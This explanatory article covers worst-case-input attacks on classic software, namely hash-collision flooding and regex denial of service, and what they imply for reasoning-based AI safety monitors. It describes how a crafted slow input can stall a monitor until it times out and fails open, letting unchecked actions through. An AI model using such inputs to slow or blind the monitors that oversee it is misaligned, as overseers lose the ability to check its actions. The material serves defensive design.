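# What worst-case input attacks on classic software imply for reasoning-based safety monitors

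## What are worst-case inputs and reasoning-based safety monitors?

A worst-case input is one that makes a program do the most work it can for an input of that length. The idea comes from the analysis of algorithms, where it helps programmers compare methods. It became a security concern because an outsider who can find and send such inputs can stall a program with very little effort. A reasoning monitor, a much more recent invention, is a language model that writes out reasoning about a text or action before judging whether it is safe. How much it writes depends on the input, so the amount of computation it uses also varies.

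### Cost as a function of the input

Programs generally take longer on longer inputs, but running time can also differ enormously between two inputs of the same length. A binary search tree is a good example. It stores items so that each one has at most two branches below it, with smaller items on the left and larger ones on the right. To insert an item, the program starts at the top, compares the new item with the one there, goes left if the new item is smaller or right if it is larger, and repeats until it reaches an empty place.

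Suppose the items are the numbers 1 to 7. If they arrive in the order 4, 2, 6, 1, 3, 5, 7, the tree fills evenly and the program makes 10 comparisons in total. If they arrive already sorted, each number is larger than everything before it and goes to the right of the last one. The tree becomes a single chain, and the program walks the whole chain for each new number, making 21 comparisons in total.

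With seven items, the difference is too small to notice. With a thousand, a random order takes about 11,000 comparisons on average and the sorted order takes 499,500. With a million, the random order needs roughly 25 million and the sorted order 500 billion. Crosby and Wallach (2003) use the same example in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* and give the growth rates as O(n log n) for the expected case and O(n²) for the sorted one, where n is the number of items. Doubling the number of items therefore slightly more than doubles the expected work for a random order and quadruples the work for the sorted order.

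The average-case cost of a program is its cost averaged over the inputs of a given length, under some assumption about how likely each input is. The worst-case cost is the maximum over those inputs. Programmers often choose algorithms by average-case cost, which is reasonable when the costly inputs are rare. For example, if twenty different items arrive in random order, the chance that they are already sorted is about 1 in 2.4 quintillion.

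That calculation stops applying once somebody chooses the order. An average describes a distribution of inputs, and an adversary who picks the inputs replaces that distribution with another. The old average is still correct for ordinary users, but only the worst case limits what the program may have to do. Slow inputs can also occur by accident, because people often feed programs lists that are already sorted. The problem is common. *Quicksort*, a popular sorting method, also averages O(n log n) but has an O(n²) worst case, as the programming guide *Avoid Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* points out. The guide advises programmers to look at an algorithm's worst-case behavior as well as its average before choosing it.

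### Amplification, and attacks that need little traffic

Amplification is the computation needed to process a chosen input divided by the computation needed to process an ordinary one. For the tree above, it is about 45 at a thousand items and about 20,000 at a million. MITRE, the US nonprofit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines the term slightly differently in its entry on amplification, comparing the resources a product consumes with the work the adversary invested. The two measures usually rise together, since sending a sorted list takes no more effort than sending a shuffled one.

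In an algorithmic complexity attack, an attacker makes a system unavailable to its legitimate users (denial of service) by sending a few worst-case inputs instead of a flood of traffic. This requires that the algorithm have an inefficient worst case and that the attacker be able to trigger it. MITRE's catalogue entry on this weakness, *CWE-407*, includes both conditions.

Flooding is a more familiar method, in which an attacker sends a server so many requests that it cannot respond to real users. *Understanding Denial-of-Service Attacks*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes it as the most common method. Each request takes little computation to process, so the attacker needs a great many of them and often sends them from a botnet, a collection of hijacked devices. Because a flood is conspicuous, it makes sense to watch for abnormal traffic and filter it out, as CISA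 recommends. This helps much less against a handful of well-formed requests that arrive at a normal rate but each take a great deal of computation.

### How a language model reads and writes

A language model handles text as tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. It works on a request in two phases. It first processes the prompt, which consists of instructions, background and the text in question. All of those tokens are available from the start, so the hardware can process many of them at once.

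Writing the answer takes longer per token than reading the input. The model generates one token, adds it to the text so far, and runs again to generate the next. It stops when it generates a marker that ends the answer or reaches a token cap, a fixed limit on the number of tokens it may generate for one input. A one-word answer takes a step or two, while a 500-token answer takes 500 steps, and each step has to wait for the previous one to finish.

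Reasoning tokens are the tokens a model generates while reasoning, before its verdict, and generating them takes most of a reasoning monitor's extra time. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) identifies this step-by-step generation as a source of substantial overhead and proposes a monitor that writes out its reasoning only when asked. An operator can count the tokens in a prompt before the model starts, but can't know the number of reasoning tokens until the model has finished.

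### Rules, classifiers and reasoning monitors

A safety monitor examines a text or an action and returns a verdict, usually allow or block. The text may be a user's request or another model's answer. The action may be a command that an AI agent (a model that operates software or machinery) is about to carry out. Much of the literature calls monitors "guardrails".

The simplest monitors apply fixed rules. They compare the input with a list of forbidden words, addresses or commands, and block anything that matches. These rules are usually quick and easy to inspect, but they cover only the cases their author anticipated.

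A classifier is a model trained on labeled examples of safe and unsafe content. It outputs a score, such as an estimated probability that a message is hateful, and the operator sets the threshold above which the system blocks the message. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company builds such classifiers by writing a policy, having people label thousands of examples according to it, and training the model on those labels. The classifier never receives the policy and has to infer the rule from the examples, so the model has to be retrained if the policy changes.

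On October 29, 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of reasoning monitors that take the policy as part of their input. The models have about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, and anyone can download and modify their weights. Each model takes a written policy and a piece of content, reasons about how the policy applies to the content, and returns a conclusion along with the reasoning. A gaming forum could write a policy on posts that discuss cheating, test it, and reword it the same afternoon without retraining the model. In March 2026, OpenAI also published policies for protecting teenagers as prompts that developers can give the model.

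Developers can choose low, medium or high reasoning effort. OpenAI's model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, presents this setting as a way to meet a product's needs for latency (the delay before a result arrives). Developers can also read the full reasoning, which helps when a verdict looks odd, but the accompanying technical report, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), warns that the reasoning may misstate the policy it is supposed to apply.

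In one internal test of the accuracy of the models' verdicts, OpenAI gave them several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under every policy. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, against 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general-purpose model of the time. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. The case for a reasoning monitor therefore rests largely on its flexibility, because it suits new kinds of harm, subtle policies, and platforms with few labeled examples.

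Reasoning takes extra time and computing power. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) compares a baseline that does not reason with ARBITER, a reasoning monitor that writes out a case for "safe" and a case for "unsafe" before deciding between them. On the same 500 prompts and the same type of chip, ARBITER averaged 0.664 seconds per prompt, about ten times the baseline's 0.067.

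The spread is wider for monitors that supervise robots. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measures how much time several monitors add to an episode, which is one task from start to finish. A purely rule-based monitor added almost no time. Monitors that call a specially trained model once per check added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds. RoboSafe, which combines rules with a language model that reasons about every low-level action before the robot performs it, added 22.81 seconds. Part of that gap comes from how often RoboSafe runs, so the gap overstates the time needed to reason about a single action.

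All of these figures are averages, and the robot figures come from safe tasks only. They are useful for budgeting, but they don't bound how long a monitor could take on an input chosen to slow it down, just as a search tree's average running time doesn't bound how long it takes on a sorted list.

Running a reasoning monitor on every input takes a lot of computing power, so operators often build a two-stage monitor that runs a lightweight check on every input and a reasoning check only on the inputs that the first check flags. OpenAI does this with Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which it modeled gpt-oss-safeguard. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers pick out the relevant content and Safety Reasoner reviews it. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of the company's launches.

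### Before or after the action

Some monitors hold an action until they reach a verdict. For example, an agent that proposes to delete a file waits and deletes it only if the monitor allows it. Other monitors check an action while it is happening or afterwards. Users don't have to wait for these checks, but a "block" verdict may come too late to stop the action.

Developers can often choose between blocking and parallel checks. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for people building agents, recommends blocking checks when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and parallel checks when speed matters more. Parallel is the default in at least one version of OpenAI's agent toolkit, and the company warns in the documentation that the agent may already have run tools by the time a check triggers. This matters much more for an agent that can cancel orders or run commands on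 a server than for one that answers questions about homework.

OpenAI's Safety Reasoner evaluates images and video step by step during generation, so it can block unsafe ones in real time. In other settings, OpenAI runs it asynchronously, so the user gets a fast response while the review continues in the background, and OpenAI can still intervene if it finds something unsafe.

### When no verdict arrives

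A monitor can fail to give a verdict because it crashes, loses its connection, hits its token cap halfway through its reasoning, or takes too long. A fail-open system then lets the input or action through, while a fail-closed system blocks it.

MITRE's *CWE-636* lists failing open as a weakness, which it defines broadly as falling back to a less secure state than the available alternatives. One of its examples is a network switch, which normally sends each message only to its intended recipient. If an attacker overfills the switch's address table, the switch may start broadcasting every message to everyone, including eavesdroppers. According to MITRE, designers typically allow this behavior to keep the product working and support costs down.

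Developers of software that monitors language models face the same choice. OpenAI's Guardrails library wraps calls to a model in safety checks. According to its *Quickstart*, if a check fails to run, the system by default continues as if nothing had triggered, which the library somewhat confusingly calls "Fail-Safe Mode". A stricter setting raises an error instead. The *Quickstart* gives the example of a misconfigured check, not a slow one, so it doesn't show that the library also lets content through when a check takes too long. For agents that do cybersecurity work, however, OpenAI advises failing closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable.

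A slow monitor is a safety problem as well as a nuisance to the people waiting for it. Suppose a monitor receives one item per second, handles them in order and needs half a second for an ordinary item, so it is idle half the time. Then an item arrives with an amplification of 100. The monitor spends 50 seconds on it while 50 others line up. Because new items keep coming, clearing the line takes another 50 seconds, so one input disrupts the service for 100 seconds.

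If the system fails open after, say, ten seconds, the slow item goes through unchecked. If the monitor keeps working on it past the deadline, many of the items waiting behind it also time out and go through unchecked. An attacker may care more about one of those than about the slow item. If the monitor checks actions only after they happen, the delay gives every harmful action in the queue more time to do damage before anyone intervenes.

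In a precedent from network security, Crosby and Wallach attacked the intrusion detector Bro using less bandwidth than a dial-up modem, and it dropped as much as 71% of its traffic without inspecting it. CISA also warns that many attackers use denial of service as a distraction while they attack something else on the same network.

Failing closed keeps unjudged actions out, but in the example above it also delays or blocks dozens of legitimate ones, so the attacker achieves an ordinary denial of service. If that happens often, the operator will come under pressure to loosen the deadline rule or switch the monitor off for the busiest customers, which would make the system fail open.

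## How did hash-collision attacks work, and what stopped them?

A hash table lets a program find a stored item almost immediately, however many items the table holds. Compilers, operating systems and web servers rely on hash tables, and languages such as Perl have them built in. Like search trees, hash tables are fast on average but slow in the worst case. In 2003, Crosby and Wallach showed that outsiders could trigger that worst case in widely used software. Good fixes already existed, but the same flaw was still turning up in 2026.

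### Buckets, chains and collisions

Every item in a hash table has a key, such as a username or the name of a field in a web form. The table is a row of numbered buckets. To choose a bucket, the program applies a hash function, which turns the key into a random-looking number called a hash value. It then divides the hash value by the number of buckets, and the remainder is the number of the bucket to use. In a table with 1,000 buckets, a key with the hash value 734,218 goes into bucket 218. To find the key later, the program repeats the calculation and looks only in that bucket.

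Two keys collide when they land in the same bucket. In a common design, each bucket holds a list, or chain, of its keys. A good hash function spreads keys evenly, and the program adds buckets as the table fills, so most chains stay very short.

Trouble starts when many keys share a bucket. Before adding a key, the program normally checks whether the table already contains it, which means comparing it with every key in the chain. The first key needs no comparisons, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on. If n keys all go into one bucket, the total is

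0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2,

or roughly n²/2. For 90,000 keys, that is about 4 billion comparisons. It practically never happens by accident. Even for ten random keys and 1,000 buckets, the chance that all ten land in the same bucket as the first is 1 in 10²⁷.

Crosby and Wallach demonstrated the attack in Perl by loading about 90,000 colliding strings into its built-in hash table. Perl 5.6.1 took 6,506 seconds, nearly two hours. Perl 5.8.0 had a different hash function, so they prepared a separate file of colliding strings for each version and ran both files through both versions. Each version took more than 6,500 seconds on the file aimed at it and under 2 seconds on the other, or more than 3,000 times as long. This showed that the slowdown came from the match between the strings and one particular hash function.

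### What an attacker needs

The attack has three requirements. The hash function must be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same key the same value, and the attacker must know which function it is. The attacker must also supply or predict everything that goes into the function. Enough of the chosen input must then reach the program for the quadratic running time to be noticeable.

Even when all three hold, the damage varies. Crosby and Wallach also attacked Squid, a program that stores copies of web pages for reuse. Squid took 14.57 minutes to load about 143,000 colliding web addresses and 10.55 minutes to load random ones, a difference of 1.7 milliseconds per request. They conceded that this was no "smoking gun". Squid probably slowed down less than Perl largely because it does a lot of other work for each request, while the Perl test did little except fill a hash table.

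### The attack on Bro

Their most worrying target was the intrusion detector Bro. It was itself a monitor that read network traffic and looked for signs of an attack, though it used rules and scripts rather than a language model.

Bro looked for port scans, in which someone tries many of a machine's ports (numbered connection points) to find out what services it runs. To detect them, it kept a hash table of which source addresses had contacted which ports. Anyone who could send packets past Bro could add entries to the table. Bro's source code was public, and its hash function was very simple.

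Crosby and Wallach used a laptop to send packets over an otherwise idle network to a Bro server with a 450 MHz processor. They first let Bro read packets at its own pace. It took 0.86 minutes to process about 64,000 random packets and 44.5 minutes to process the same number of colliding ones. Bro spent nearly all of the extra time on the hash table. Its speed fell from about 1,200 packets per second to 24, roughly a 50-fold slowdown.

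They then sent the packets live. When packets arrived faster than Bro could read them, they queued up until the operating system discarded the excess. At 16 kilobits per second, Bro missed 31% of the traffic when the colliding packets arrived in sequence and 71% when they arrived in a more damaging order. Ten times the bandwidth raised the figure only to 78%.

The losses also came in waves. When Bro fell behind, the queue filled and the operating system discarded almost every packet for a while. That gave Bro time to catch up, and then the cycle began again with an even longer chain. The 71% average loss therefore included periods when Bro received almost no traffic. In the terms used for safety monitors, Bro failed open. Crosby and Wallach pointed out that other attacks could go undetected during these periods, and that slowing Bro down would be an excellent first step for someone planning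 one.

On this hardware, Bro could handle only about 400 kilobits per second of ordinary connection requests, so a plain flood would have overwhelmed it too, but the collision attack needed only one twenty-fifth of that bandwidth. The test also ran only the port-scan detector, while a production server would have run other tasks as well. On the other hand, the experimenters shortened one of Bro's timeouts from five minutes to 30 seconds to speed up the tests, and they expected the default setting to produce longer and larger swings.

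### Balanced trees

Crosby and Wallach assumed that attackers can read a program's source code, so keeping the algorithm secret would not stop them. The remaining defenses are to process collisions quickly, make them unpredictable, or limit how many a program accepts.

A balanced tree prevents the slowdown. It is a search tree that rearranges itself as items arrive, so it can't turn into a single long chain. A red-black tree, a common type, never has more than 2 log₂(n + 1) levels. With 90,000 keys, an insertion takes at most 32 comparisons, and all the insertions together take fewer than 3 million, compared with 4 billion for the chain.

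This bound holds for every input, even from an attacker who knows everything about the program, because it doesn't depend on a secret. But ordinary operations take somewhat longer as the tree grows, while a hash table's average time per operation stays constant. The tree also needs keys that can be ordered. Aumasson and Bernstein (2012), in *SipHash*, observe that such structures avoid hash-collision attacks entirely. They add that programmers still use hash tables everywhere because hash tables have a reputation for being simpler and faster.

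### Keyed and universal hashing

A program can also keep its hash table and use a secret number to choose the hash function at random when it starts. Cryptographers call this number a key, hence "keyed hashing", but "seed" avoids confusion with the keys in the table. An attacker who knows the general design but not the seed can't tell which inputs will collide. A hash table gives the same answers whatever the seed, so the randomness affects only its speed. It is less obvious whether secret randomness could help a reasoning monitor as much.

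Carter and Wegman had worked out what such a function must guarantee in 1979. Thorup (2015), in *High Speed Hashing for Integers and Strings*, gives the definition. A randomly chosen function h, which assigns keys to m buckets, is universal if for any two different keys x and y,

Pr[h(x) = h(y)] ≤ 1/m.

The probability is over the random choice of h, which must be independent of x and y. No pair of keys is more likely to collide than if each key went into a random bucket.

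Carter and Wegman's classic example for whole-number keys is

h(x) = ((ax + b) mod p) mod m,

where "mod" means the remainder after division, p is a prime number at least as large as the number of possible keys, and a and b form the random seed, with a not zero. For two different keys x and y, as a and b run through all their possible values, the intermediate results (ax + b) mod p and (ay + b) mod p take every pair of different values exactly once. Fewer than one in m of those pairs leave the same remainder when divided by m, so the two keys collide with probability below 1/m.

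The expected length of a chain follows in a few steps. Suppose the table holds a set S of n keys and the program looks up a new key x. For each stored key y, let I(y) be 1 if y is in the same bucket as x and 0 if it isn't. The number of keys the program has to check is the sum of all the I(y). The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even if the individual collisions aren't independent, so

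E[chain length] = Σ E[I(y)] = Σ Pr[h(y) = h(x)] ≤ n/m,

where both sums run over the n keys in S. If the table has at least as many buckets as keys, the expected chain holds at most one key. Some faster functions guarantee only a collision probability of 2/m, which at most doubles the expected length.

With 131,072 buckets, inserting 90,000 keys then takes at most about 31,000 comparisons on average, which is the earlier 4 billion divided by the number of buckets. This holds for any 90,000 distinct keys, even if an attacker chose them, as long as the attacker knew nothing about the seed when choosing.

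The guarantee is weaker than a balanced tree's because it concerns an average. Knudsen (2017), in *Linear Hashing is Awesome*, proved that when essentially the same function hashes n keys into n buckets, the expected length of the longest chain is at most about the cube root of n, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 90,000 keys, the cube root is about 45. An unlucky lookup may therefore take many times more comparisons than a typical one, but far fewer than 90,000.

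Programmers worried that universal hashing would be slow. Crosby and Wallach compared a universal function tuned for short inputs with a simple insecure one, using data too large for the processor's fast memory. The universal function processed 33 megabytes per second and the insecure one 50. In a preliminary test inside Perl, switching to a universal function changed the running time of two scripts by no more than 10% either way. Crosby and Wallach concluded that there was "no excuse" for not at least benchmarking universal hashing in production systems.

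### Size limits

The crudest fix is to cap the number of items, which also caps the quadratic cost of processing them. The Apache web server used to be vulnerable to a quadratic slowdown when a request repeated the same header field many times, so its developers set a default limit of 100 fields per request. Building a chain of 100 colliding keys takes only 4,950 comparisons. The worst case is still quadratic, but the delay is too short to notice.

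However, the limit has to be low enough. Crosby and Wallach reported that the security researcher Florian Weimer found that 400 packets per second could overload a four-processor Linux server by attacking a table of network routes, even though that table also had a size limit.

A program may also limit how far it searches each chain. In 1999, Bernstein released a cache for DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. If the cache checks 100 entries in a chain without finding a match, it stops and treats the entry as missing. A comment in the source code, written four years before the Bro experiment, describes this as protection against "hash flooding", which became another name for the attack. Stopping early is harmless because the program can look the address up again elsewhere.

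Aumasson and Bernstein note that a cache can throw away unusual data, but most applications have to store everything they receive. A program that keeps customer accounts in a hash table, for example, can't drop the 101st customer in a bucket. It can, however, treat a long chain as a warning. *Adaptive Hashing* (2026) proposes tables that change their hash function to suit the keys they hold, and suggests a maximum chain length as the basis of a defense that works with any hash function.

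### The attack returns in 2011

These ideas predated 2003, and Perl was only one of many languages with a predictable hash function. On December 28, 2011, oCERT (2011), a group that coordinated security reports for open-source software, announced that Java, PHP, Python, Ruby, Google's V8 JavaScript engine and several web servers were vulnerable to what it called a "practically identical" attack. Alexander Klink and Julian Wälde had reported the problem that September.

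Web servers were especially vulnerable because they typically put the fields of a submitted form into a hash table before the application processed them, and many allowed too many fields. Klink and Wälde found that 500 kilobytes of form data chosen to collide could occupy a PHP server's processor for a minute.

Many developers responded by adding randomness to their existing hash functions. Aumasson and Bernstein showed that this often wasn't enough. Python's developers, for example, introduced an optional random seed in April 2012, but an attacker could recover it from just two hash values. The 2011 warning didn't include Ruby's 1.9 series because that series already used a random seed. But in November 2012, oCERT (2012) reported that it was vulnerable, along with several other Ruby and Java implementations, because attackers could still predict collisions in its hash function.

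Aumasson and Bernstein also criticized the universal functions that Crosby and Wallach had recommended. The mathematics was sound, but it assumed that attackers learn nothing about the seed. A lookup takes slightly longer when it meets a colliding key, so response times may reveal which keys share a bucket. Because the recommended functions have such a regular structure, an attacker can work out the seed from a moderate number of these clues. Some applications also list their entries in hash order, which reveals more.

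SipHash, their replacement, is a hash function with a secret 128-bit key. They designed it so that an attacker who can see the bucket numbers for strings of the attacker's choice still can't predict the bucket of another string. There is no proof of this. As is normal for fast cryptography, the evidence is that attempts to break the function have failed. SipHash takes 141 processor cycles to hash a 16-byte string on one AMD chip, compared with 600 for MD5, an older cryptographic function, and 82 and 126 for two popular functions without comparable security.

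Even against a perfect keyed function, an attacker can send random strings, watch which ones collide and keep those. Aumasson and Bernstein estimate that collecting n colliding strings this way requires sending about n² strings in all. A million strings would produce a chain of about a thousand, whereas with a predictable function all million could go into the same chain. Ruby's developers used SipHash in their 2012 fix.

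### Java switches to trees

Java's developers first tried a different hash function for strings. It didn't help with other types of key, and it took up extra memory in every string. For Java 8, they replaced it with the design Duigou (2013) describes in *JEP 180*. A bucket starts as a chain and switches to a balanced tree once it holds more than a certain number of items. This reduces the worst-case time for an operation in a crowded bucket from O(n) to O(log n), while uncrowded buckets remain chains. *When to Treeify Hash Table Buckets* (2026) attributes the change partly to collision attacks.

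The improvement applies only to keys that Java can put in order, and it leaves out two classes, Hashtable and WeakHashMap. Hashtable dates from Java 1.0, and some old programs depend on the order in which it lists its contents, which trees might have changed. In WeakHashMap, which lets the system discard unused keys, the added complexity slowed benchmarks too much. Both classes also lost the alternative string hashing. Java therefore offers a bound for every input, but a programmer who picks the wrong class doesn't get it.

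### Recurrences in 2025 and 2026

Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers using the Chrome browser's V8 engine, has needed repairs repeatedly. V8's *About that hash flooding vulnerability in Node.js…* recounts how an emergency fix for a hash-flooding flaw in 2017 noticeably slowed Node.js's start-up until V8's developers found a better one.

The problem came back in 2025, when V8 adopted a faster hash function called rapidhash, whose constants were written into the code instead of being randomly seeded. An attacker could produce collisions without knowing any secret. Node.js' *Tuesday, July 15, 2025 Security Releases* (2025) rated the flaw high severity and noted that the V8 team didn't classify it as a security vulnerability. Both positions make sense, because a malicious page in a browser freezes its own tab, which the user can close, while a single request to a server can hold up everyone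 else's.

On March 24, 2026, the Node.js project fixed another hole, which affected every version it then supported. V8 had never used a seed when hashing strings that look like whole numbers, such as "1234". Node.js' *Tuesday, March 24, 2026 Security Releases* (2026) rated the hole medium severity and identified the usual trigger as a server reading JSON, a common data format, from an outsider. About 2 megabytes of chosen data could hang the program for roughly half a minute on a powerful laptop.

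V8 had not scrambled the hashes of these strings because it stored the number inside the hash value, which let it read "1234" as a number without examining the text again. An ordinary cryptographic hash would have removed that shortcut. *Developing a minimally HashDoS resistant, yet quickly reversible integer hash for V8* (Cheung, 2026) describes the compromise, which is a scrambling function that uses secret random multipliers. V8 has access to them, so it can reverse the scrambling.

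To test the scrambling, the developers changed one bit of the input at a time and checked whether each bit of the output flipped half the time. On their scale, 0 is perfect and 1,000 means no mixing. Across 50 sets of random secrets, two rounds of scrambling averaged 7.92, but the worst set scored 40.37. A third round lowered the average to 0.50 and the worst score to 1.68. These are good statistical results, but they don't prove that an attacker can't find a pattern.

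Cheung calls the result "minimally" resistant. The argument for it depends on attackers not seeing the hash values, and on network delays and other server activity usually making it impractical to infer them from response times. In 2012, however, Aumasson and Bernstein argued that an attacker who can repeat a query often enough can average out this timing noise. If they are right about a particular server, the 2026 repair offers less protection than SipHash would.

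Many servers also limited the size of requests, which had been containing much of the damage from this flaw before anyone reported it. Express, a popular framework for Node.js, rejects request bodies over 100 kilobytes by default, which Cheung cites as an example of why the attack didn't work equally well everywhere. A 100-kilobyte request is a twentieth the size of the 2-megabyte one. If the work grows with the square of the size, it takes about a four-hundredth of the time, or less than a tenth of a second. An attacker could still send many such requests, but that starts to look like an ordinary flooding attack.

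## How did regex denial of service work, and what stopped it?

Regular expressions, or regexes, are the other classic case of software that an outsider can stall with a short input. A regex is a pattern that describes a set of strings. Programs use regexes to validate email addresses, pull dates out of logs and look for attacks in web traffic. Many programming languages match them with a method whose running time can double with every extra letter of input. Ken Thompson, who later helped create Unix, published a method without this problem in 1968. Protecting a hash table slows it down slightly at most, but Thompson's method can't handle some features that programmers rely on, which is largely why the slower method stayed in use.

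### Two ways to match a pattern

Most characters in a regex stand for themselves. A vertical bar means "or", so `cat|dog` matches either word. A star means "repeat any number of times, including none", so `ab*` matches a, ab, abb and so on.

A regex engine compares a regex with a text. It can treat the regex as a machine with a fixed number of states, each marking a place in the pattern. Each character of the text moves the machine from one state to another, and the text matches if the machine can finish in a final state. *Regular Expression Matching Can Be Simple And Fast* (Cox, 2007) describes a construction in which the number of states never exceeds the length of the regex.

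Matching is difficult because one character may fit several arrows. Suppose the regex is `abab|abbb` and the text is `abbb`. When the engine reads the `a`, it can't yet determine which alternative will match.

When a pattern offers alternatives, a backtracking engine tries one and goes back to try another if the first fails. Matching abab|abbb against the text abbb, it tries abab, fails at the third letter, then returns to the start and matches abbb. Many languages use this method, as did Henry Spencer's 1994 regex library. A lockstep engine, Thompson's design, follows both alternatives at once. After each character it updates a list of all the states the machine could be in, so it reads the text only once.

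### Tracing a failed match

The textbook example is the pattern `(aa*)*`. The part in parentheses matches a group of one or more a's, and the outer star allows any number of groups. If the pattern has to match the whole of the text `aaab`, it fails because it has no place for a b, but a backtracking engine has to try every way of dividing the a's into groups before it can report the failure.

The regex engine first puts all three a's in one group and fails when it reaches the b. It then gives one a back and tries a group of two followed by a group of one, which fails at the same b. Altogether it tries (aaa), (aa)(a), (aa), (a)(aa), (a)(a)(a), (a)(a), (a) and no group at all. Each attempt fails either at the b or because it stops with an a left over. That makes eight failed attempts, or 2³, for three a's.

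Each additional a doubles the number of dead ends, because the engine can either add it to the current group or start a new one. With 30 a's before the b, there are 2³⁰ dead ends, or about 1.07 billion. If the last letter were another a, the first attempt would succeed after about 30 steps, so the b multiplies the work by tens of millions.

Some slow patterns are less severe. In `a*a*`, the engine only has to choose where each star stops, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. For 30 letters, that is on the order of 900 steps, while a linear method needs about 30. Doubling the text to 60 letters raises the linear figure to 60, the quadratic one to 3,600 and the exponential one to more than a quintillion.

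Measured times follow the same curve. In Ruby's *Introduce the cache-based optimization for Regexp matching*, a closely related pattern takes 8.6 seconds on 28 a's and a b. Two more letters should quadruple that to about 34 seconds, and Fujinami (2023) reports 31 seconds in *Make Regexp#match much faster*.

*Static Detection of DoS Vulnerabilities in Programs that use Regular Expressions* (Wüstholz, Olivo and colleagues, 2017) proved when this doubling can happen. The machine must have a reachable state with two different routes back to itself that read the same letters, and the match must still be able to fail afterwards. Each return to that state then doubles the number of paths.

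A lockstep engine avoids this. On aaab, it reads the first a and lists two possible states, either inside a group or just finished with one. The list stays the same after the second and third a. The b fits none of the arrows, so the list becomes empty and the engine reports failure after four characters. Several paths can lead to the same state, but the engine doesn't need to track them separately because what can happen next depends only on the state.

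A machine with m states can have exponentially many paths through it, but the list never holds more than m entries. Matching a text of length n therefore takes O(mn) time, and this guarantee, like a balanced tree's, doesn't depend on keeping anything secret. If the programmer fixes the regex in advance, the time grows linearly with the text's length, whatever the text contains.

Cox compared the two methods on a regex designed to be hard for backtracking. Perl needed more than 60 seconds to process a text of 29 letters. Cox's lockstep program, written in fewer than 400 lines of C, needed 20 microseconds for the same text. Cox estimated that Perl would need over 10¹⁵ years for 100 letters.

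### Stack Overflow, 2016

On July 20, 2016, the programming forum Stack Overflow went down for 34 minutes because a post contained about 20,000 consecutive spaces. ADTmag's *Malformed Stack Overflow Post Chokes Regex, Crashes Site* (2016) quotes the company's explanation at length.

The site used a regex to trim spaces from the ends of lines. In this post, 20,000 spaces came before some other text, so there was nothing to trim. The engine started at the first space, checked all 20,000, found more text after them and failed to match. It then started again from the second space and checked 19,999, and so on, for a total of about 200 million checks. The number of checks grows quadratically, far more slowly than the doubling in `(aa*)*`, but there were enough spaces to make the match slow anyway.

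The post also appeared on the home page, so every visit ran the regex again. The load balancer, which distributes visitors among the servers, fetched the same page to test whether each server was healthy. When the page became slow, the load balancer took the servers out of service and the whole site went down. Funky Penguin's *lazy monitoring breaks stuff* quotes Stack Overflow as saying that, without the health check, everything except the home page would probably have stayed available.

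Stack Overflow replaced the regex with a simple text function. It also planned to audit its other regexes and give staff a way to turn off the health check.

### Cloudflare, 2019

Cloudflare relays traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. Its web application firewall is a rule-based safety monitor that compares requests with thousands of rules, many of which contain regexes. On July 2, 2019, one of these rules took down the traffic it was supposed to protect. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) is an account by the engineer who originally wrote the firewall.

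At 13:42 UTC, a Cloudflare engineer released a new firewall rule for detecting malicious scripts. The rule was in a test mode that blocked nothing, but the firewall still ran it on real traffic. The rule contained a regex that backtracked heavily, and within minutes it had exhausted the capacity of the processors that handled Cloudflare's web traffic worldwide. Visitors to customers' websites saw error pages, and at one point Cloudflare had lost 80% of its traffic.

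The part of the regex that caused the damage amounts to `.*.*=.*`, which means "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything". Matching `x=x` takes 23 steps. With 20 x's after the equals sign, it takes 555. With 20 x's and no equals sign, the engine takes 4,067 steps to find that there is no match.

Staff at first suspected a new kind of attack, but by 14:00 they had traced the problem to the firewall. They had trouble switching it off because their internal tools ran behind Cloudflare's own network. They disabled it at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal two minutes later, ending a 27-minute outage.

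Several safeguards had failed. A few weeks earlier, an engineer had mistakenly removed the firewall's protection against regexes that took too much processor time, during work to make the firewall use less of it. The tests checked whether the firewall blocked malicious requests and let legitimate ones through, but not how much processor time it used. Cloudflare normally released software in stages, starting with its own employees, but it exempted firewall rules so that it could respond quickly to new threats.

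While the firewall was stuck, the system failed closed, so legitimate visitors couldn't get through. Cloudflare's emergency fix was to turn the firewall off, which made the system fail open. Customers' sites went without that layer of protection for 45 minutes, until Cloudflare turned the firewall back on at 14:52, although the company's other defenses kept working.

Cloudflare restored the missing protection and inspected all 3,868 of its managed rules. It also announced that it would replace the engine with either RE2, a lockstep engine from Google, or Rust's regex engine. Graham-Cumming considered the smaller change of making each star match as little text as possible instead of as much as possible. That cuts the 555 steps to 11, but it doesn't help if the regex also requires a semicolon at the end. Rewriting a pattern to handle one slow input can leave others just as slow.

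### Repairing the engines

Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 35 research papers on regex denial of service (ReDoS) and examined the regex engines of nine programming languages. The table lists the defenses they found and their safety rating for each engine.

| Language | Defense | On by default? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust, Go | Lockstep matching only | Yes | Safe |
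| Ruby | Memoization, with a timeout as backup | Yes, for memoization | Partial |
| JavaScript (Node.js) | Additional lockstep engine | No | Partial |
| C# (.NET) | Additional linear-time engine; timeout | No | Partial |
| Java | Limited caching | Yes | Partial |
| Perl | Caching; limits on steps | Yes | Partial |
| PHP | Limits on steps | Yes | Partial |
| Python | None | n/a | Not safe |

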